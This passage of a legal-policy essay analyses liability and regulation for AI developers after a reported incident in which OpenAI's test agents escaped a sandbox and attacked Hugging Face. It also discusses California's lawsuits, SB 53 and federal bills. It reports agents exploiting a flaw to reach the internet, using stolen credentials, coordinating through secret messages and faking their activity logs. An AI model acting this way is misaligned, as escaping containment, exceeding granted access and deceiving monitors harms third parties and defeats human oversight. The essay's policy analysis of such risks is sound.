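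Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has set out an argument that the Act covers internal use. The Act also applies when a company puts a system into service for itself, or when people in the EU use a foreign system's output. On that reading, a developer whose staff use an unreleased model to write software has deployed it. The argument is sensible, but it is less useful for an agent that escaped during a cybersecurity test, because the developer can say it was only testing the agent.

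The lifecycle argument is stronger if the developer later releases the same model, because the Act then plainly applies to the model, and training and testing were steps towards its release. If the developer retires the model after the accident, there may never be a product to regulate. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies could respond to an investigation by saying they had shut down one model and moved to another.

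The exemption may be too narrow for academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that those who publish models alongside their papers could lose its protection and face duties written for large companies. A university group could therefore have duties for sharing a harmless model, even though a large developer has none for a dangerous model it keeps unreleased. Legislators could correct this by basing the duties for unreleased models on what a system can do and what it can access, such as the open internet.

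The amended general law has a similar gap. Under the revised directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out to Soares that a developer could argue that the product left its control against the developer's will. The directive also covers only individuals' losses, so a company could not use it to claim compensation for damage an agent did to its systems. The company would have to rely on national negligence law, under which a court can consider how carefully the developer contained its agent, whether or not the model was ever for sale.

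## Frontier developers and the risk of very large harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the company's account. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It kept them in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and got in partly by using stolen credentials.

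Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left secret messages for each other, and that 700 joined the attack.

Much of what the public knows comes from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that investigated with OpenAI's permission. They could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded.

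The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the obvious law for a break-in, but its main offences require a person to enter a computer knowingly or intentionally without permission. OpenAI had told its models to hack inside the test but had not told them to leave it. This is the kind of gap Lessig looked for, because the old rule depends on an intruder with a guilty mind. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a breach. A state can avoid both problems by asking a court to stop a dangerous practice, which does not require proving a crime or a victim's losses.

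### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute.

The unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. If the state can prove this, it has a strong deception claim, because an assurance of constant oversight is specific enough to be false. The state does not have to show that the assurance caused the attack.

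The nuisance claim is less certain. The state argues that careless testing endangers everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself. OpenAI can answer that its agents broke into particular companies' servers, which are private property rather than something the public shares, such as a street or river. It can also argue that the attack ended after two and a half days, so there is nothing left to stop.

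California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, though it reduced the number of homes covered. The companies later settled for $305 million. But lead paint remains a danger until somebody removes it, so the state needs to show that the danger from OpenAI's testing continues too. Its best evidence is the company's reported admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

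Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also seeks civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation under the unfair competition law. The maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if each of 80 escapes counted as one violation, but $2.5 billion if each of a million misled customers did. An order to change practices would matter more than a $200,000 penalty because it would work like a safety regulation for one company.

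The state also complains that its investigation produced little. It served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. A judge can now order the company to disclose more, but the state first had to file a lawsuit, four months after the attack.

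The state has not based its case on SB 53, California's special law on frontier developers. Neither the title page nor the opening of the complaint mentions it. The state could still use SB 53, because the unfair competition law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. Pointing to other labs is a weak defence, since the tugboat owners of 1932 lost even though most other tugs also lacked radios. It is a better argument about remedies, because an order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to run the same tests. A rule for the whole industry would be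 fairer and more useful.

### The suit to stop development

Four days earlier, four nonprofit organisations had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the same court. Claims Journal reports that they want to block further development of the most advanced models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, in which agents allegedly gained access to an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

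To sue under the unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed an organisation to meet this test by showing that it had spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission. That ruling may help the nonprofits. But California judges can decline unfair competition cases that would require them to make complex economic policy, and halting frontier AI development would be a major economic decision.

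It would also bind only the defendants. A developer in another country, or an American startup that the nonprofits did not sue, could carry on. The judge could instead issue a narrower order, such as one barring the companies from testing hacking skills on any system with a route to the internet. That would address the July attack directly, and a court could check compliance without deciding whether the industry should exist.

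### A worked example

Both suits concern incidents that did limited damage. The problem of judgment-proof companies, which Shavell identified, becomes extreme when the harm is much larger. The figures below are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A better system for containing its agents would cost $3 billion and cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion. Society would gain $5 billion for a cost of $3 billion, so the developer ought to buy the system.

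Now suppose the developer has only $50 billion to lose. After a catastrophe it would pay $50 billion and go bankrupt, so its expected liability is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. The precaution would reduce this to $0.25 billion. The developer declines, because it would be spending $3 billion to save $0.25 billion. It would come out ahead only if it had more than $600 billion to lose, because 0.5% of $600 billion is $3 billion.

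A developer might also escape liability, because victims may not be able to tell whose AI agent hurt them or to prove that the developer was careless. If the developer has only an even chance of being held liable, a precaution saves it half as much in expected damages as it would if liability were certain.

| What the developer can lose | Chance of being held liable | Saving from the precaution | Buys it for $3 billion? |
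|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 100% | $0.25 billion | No |
| $600 billion | 100% | $3 billion | Breaks even |
| $1 trillion | 100% | $5 billion | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 50% | $2.5 billion | No |

Once the chance of being held liable falls below 60%, the precaution costs more than it saves for every developer, however rich.

The example leaves out some reasons for caution. A company also fears losing customers, and its staff would suffer the same catastrophe. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, a later model, until it could add stronger security, though no court had ordered it to. But OpenAI did this after the attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed it, and a company under pressure from competitors may not be as careful before its first accident.

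The example is also not an argument against liability for smaller harms. A developer with $50 billion could pay for a $10 billion accident in full, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it the right incentive as long as the victims can find and sue it.

### Can liability be repaired?

One reply is to require developers to carry insurance, as states do for drivers. If the developer had to buy $700 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $7 billion without the precaution and $3.5 billion with it. The developer would buy the precaution because doing so would save $3.5 billion in premiums. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards, and these inspections would provide some of the oversight that investigators could not provide after the July attack.

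Cover of $700 billion would be hard to find. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and together these provide roughly $16 billion. The same amount of cover for the AI developer would reduce its premium by only $80 million. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, which do not exist for AI catastrophes, and they can reward only the precautions they know how to check. Compulsory insurance is a good idea for accidents costing billions, and it would protect victims of small developers in particular, but it can't make a developer bear the full cost of a trillion-dollar harm.

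Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a more original remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A developer bankrupted by a catastrophe cannot pay damages for it, so he would have courts make it pay for the risk earlier, when a similar failure causes a smaller injury. The developer would owe compensation for that injury and punitive damages for the larger harm it had risked.

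Suppose the same weak containment also gives the developer a 20% chance of an accident that costs another company $100 million, and the precaution halves that chance to 10%. With ordinary compensation, the precaution saves the developer an expected $10 million (10% of $100 million). But if a court would award $40 billion for the near miss, the precaution saves $4 billion, and the developer buys it. A company with $50 billion could pay the award. The developer also chooses the precaution, so no official needs to know which one works best.

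Weil's proposal is the best answer to the judgment-proof problem within tort law, but it would require large changes. Punitive damages usually depend on malice or something close to it, and many near misses will involve only ordinary carelessness. The $40 billion award is also 400 times the injury, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. If punitive damages were nine times the compensation, the total would be $1 billion and the precaution would save only $100 million. The Court has let juries consider harm that could have happened, which supports the proposal, but it has also forbidden them to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred, and each side's experts would give very different figures.

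Weil's remedy works only if somebody learns of the near miss and sues. A developer facing a $40 billion award would have a strong reason to hide a near miss, and a victim might never discover whose agent had attacked it. Courts could apply the remedy much better if a special rule required developers to report such accidents.

Weil also supports strict liability, which courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. It helps most where carelessness is hard to prove. If it raised the chance of being held liable from 50% to 90%, the developer that can pay $1 trillion would save $4.5 billion by buying the precaution, and so would buy it. The developer with $50 billion would still save less than $0.25 billion, so strict liability would make almost no difference to its decision. Victims would still have to show which company's system caused the harm.

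For the largest harms, then, even improved liability leaves a gap that only duties imposed beforehand can fill. A rule requiring the $3 billion precaution works whatever the developer's assets, if the state can stop a company that ignores it. But the state must know that the precaution is worth its cost. If the precaution only cut the risk from 1% to 0.8%, the developer would have to spend $3 billion to prevent $2 billion of expected harm.

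### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but it does not require any particular precaution. The law generally defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

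The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists further duties. Developers must review the framework every year and publish a report on each new frontier model. They may not lie about catastrophic risks, and every three months they must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about risks from their internal use of models. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

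These duties add information that tort law does not provide, so a plaintiff can compare what a developer did with what it said it would do. But the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to a release from the California State Senate, and the maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. In the worked example, a developer that had promised the $3 billion precaution would save money by keeping its promise only if it otherwise expected more than 3,000 such fines.

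Breaches are also hard to establish because each company controls its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a new model, which OpenAI denied. They disagreed largely about what OpenAI's own framework required. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

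### The incident nobody had to report

Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" also has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Jonathan Snow, an official at that office, told legislators on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", although it looks like exactly the kind of event the rule was written for.

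The law recognises four kinds of incident. The first is tampering with or stealing a model's weights, and the second is losing control of a model. Both count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Nobody was reported hurt in July, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

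The attack arguably fits this last description. METR found, according to Mission Local, that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its monitors. Snow spoke before METR published its report in late August. But the office later said that the law was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", and a developer deciding whether to report is likely to follow the office's view.

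Legislators widened the gap shortly before they passed the bill. An official analysis for the California State Assembly lists late amendments that narrowed the definition of certain incidents to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The first change defeats much of the purpose of incident reports. Aviation authorities collect reports of near collisions because near collisions happen more often than crashes and reveal the same faults.

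A broader law might have done better. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener says it would have covered the July attack. Its reporting rules plausibly would have, but a yearly audit might well have missed a flaw that nobody knew about. An auditor could still have asked why OpenAI was testing unfiltered hacking agents in an environment with any link to the outside.

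OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to extend it. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would cover what happened in July and would not depend on anyone getting hurt.

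California could also close the gap without a rule about AI. Its data breach law already makes many companies tell people when intruders have taken their information. The legislature could also require anyone who learns that their software has broken into someone else's system to promptly tell the victim and the state. This rule would cover both an AI agent and a computer worm that escaped from a laboratory, so nobody would have to decide whether the developer was large enough or the model advanced enough for the rule to apply.

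### Employees who raise concerns

Staff often know about a danger before any official does. California's general employment law already protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It helps less when an employee thinks a lawful experiment could be disastrous, a situation that is likely in a field with few safety rules. SB 53 protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if their employer has broken no law.

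The whistleblower protection is a useful addition, but few people qualify. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* explains that it covers employees in critical safety roles but not freelancers, temporary staff and thousands of other workers. A security engineer who saw AI agents contacting outside servers might not know whether her job qualified. California could protect everyone who works for a developer, since a warning is equally valuable whatever the person's job title.

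### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also makes large developers publish safety plans. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's usual 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The bill New York legislators first passed was stronger, requiring reports even when serious harm was only possible, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it after legislators accepted amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. This makes compliance simpler for companies that work in both states, but it probably means that New York's law, like California's, would not have informed officials about an attack like the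 one in July.

### The federal proposals

Three proposals in Congress would go much further than either state has. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

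| Measure | What is distinctive | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published plans and incident reports, in force since January 2026 | Most incidents count only after serious harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports within 72 hours and a state oversight office | Similar definitions to California's |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal evaluations and power to block models | No binding federal safety standards |
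| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Approval comes after much of the training and testing |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies and liability to third parties | Most measures would start after 18 months |

The power to block a model can prevent harm even if the developer has no assets to pay damages, so it addresses the judgment-proof problem in a way that reports alone cannot. But a rule requiring approval before release, as in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would not by itself have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the attack happened during testing and at least one of the models involved had not been released.

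Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance, because they could have questioned the test's design in May or June, when the first irregularities appeared. A law could have given them the access that OpenAI denied to METR. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would provide such evaluators and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would remove some of the uncertainty Hugging Face would face in court, but third parties could still recover no more than the developer could pay.

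Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators from both parties want to go further, with civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The threat of prison does not depend on a company's assets, so it could influence executives whom a damages award would not. But criminal law normally punishes people for what they knew or intended, so a prosecutor would have to show which executive knew enough about a test to deserve punishment.

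### Capture and cost

Dickinson's worry that large companies shape special rules to suit themselves also applies here. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 could create a "moat" around established developers by making smaller ones pay for staff, monitoring and review committees. OpenAI had made a similar point when it opposed state rules in 2025, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not.

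The revenue threshold reduces this problem, because a startup earning less than $500 million a year is exempt from most of SB 53. Kimura's concern would become serious if legislators later extended the rules to smaller companies. He also rightly accepted that a rule can both help OpenAI's business and be necessary for safety. OpenAI's motives are a reason to check its drafting closely, particularly its narrow definition of an incident, but they do not make the duty to monitor a bad idea.

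Capture can also happen after a law passes. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to depend on its staff for information or hope for a job there. Legislators could rotate them between companies and restrict where they work afterwards. Even imperfect government evaluators could be more independent than the July inquiry, whose scope OpenAI had limited.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes OpenAI as saying that its stronger security had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though OpenAI gave no total. Delays also harm the public if a model would have helped to find a medicine or repair a security flaw. A rule covering only tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, would cost much less than one covering every training run, and would still have covered the test that went wrong.

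### Speech and thresholds that age

Developers can challenge disclosure rules under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In December 2025 xAI sued over a different California law, which requires generative AI developers to reveal information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

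Courts usually let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as the ingredients in food, but they are more suspicious of laws that make a company publish opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that its views on catastrophic risk are also opinions. The argument is weaker against confidential incident reports, which record what happened and go only to the state. It is weaker still against a rule on how to isolate a test environment, because such a rule regulates conduct. California chose transparency partly because it seemed less burdensome, but a direct safety requirement may be easier to defend against this argument.

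A threshold based on training cost can also become outdated. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and an analysis for the California State Assembly noted that only new legislation could change that figure. Suppose a model cost $160 million to train in 2024, and the cost of training an equally capable one halved every year. By 2026 a developer could train such a model for $40 million, and the law would not apply to it. Newsom gave a related reason for his veto, arguing that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security".

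SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses thresholds. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's figure, and imposes most duties only on companies above the revenue limit. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model but little revenue would be exempt from those duties. State agencies must review the definitions and recommend changes, but the legislature would have to enact them.

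Legislators could keep the revenue limit for paperwork such as long annual reports, since revenue is a sensible test of who can afford to write them. But revenue is a poor basis for deciding who must keep hacking agents away from the internet, because a small developer can cause the same damage as a large one and is less able to pay for it. That duty could instead apply to anyone who removes a model's safeguards to measure how well it can attack other people's computers.
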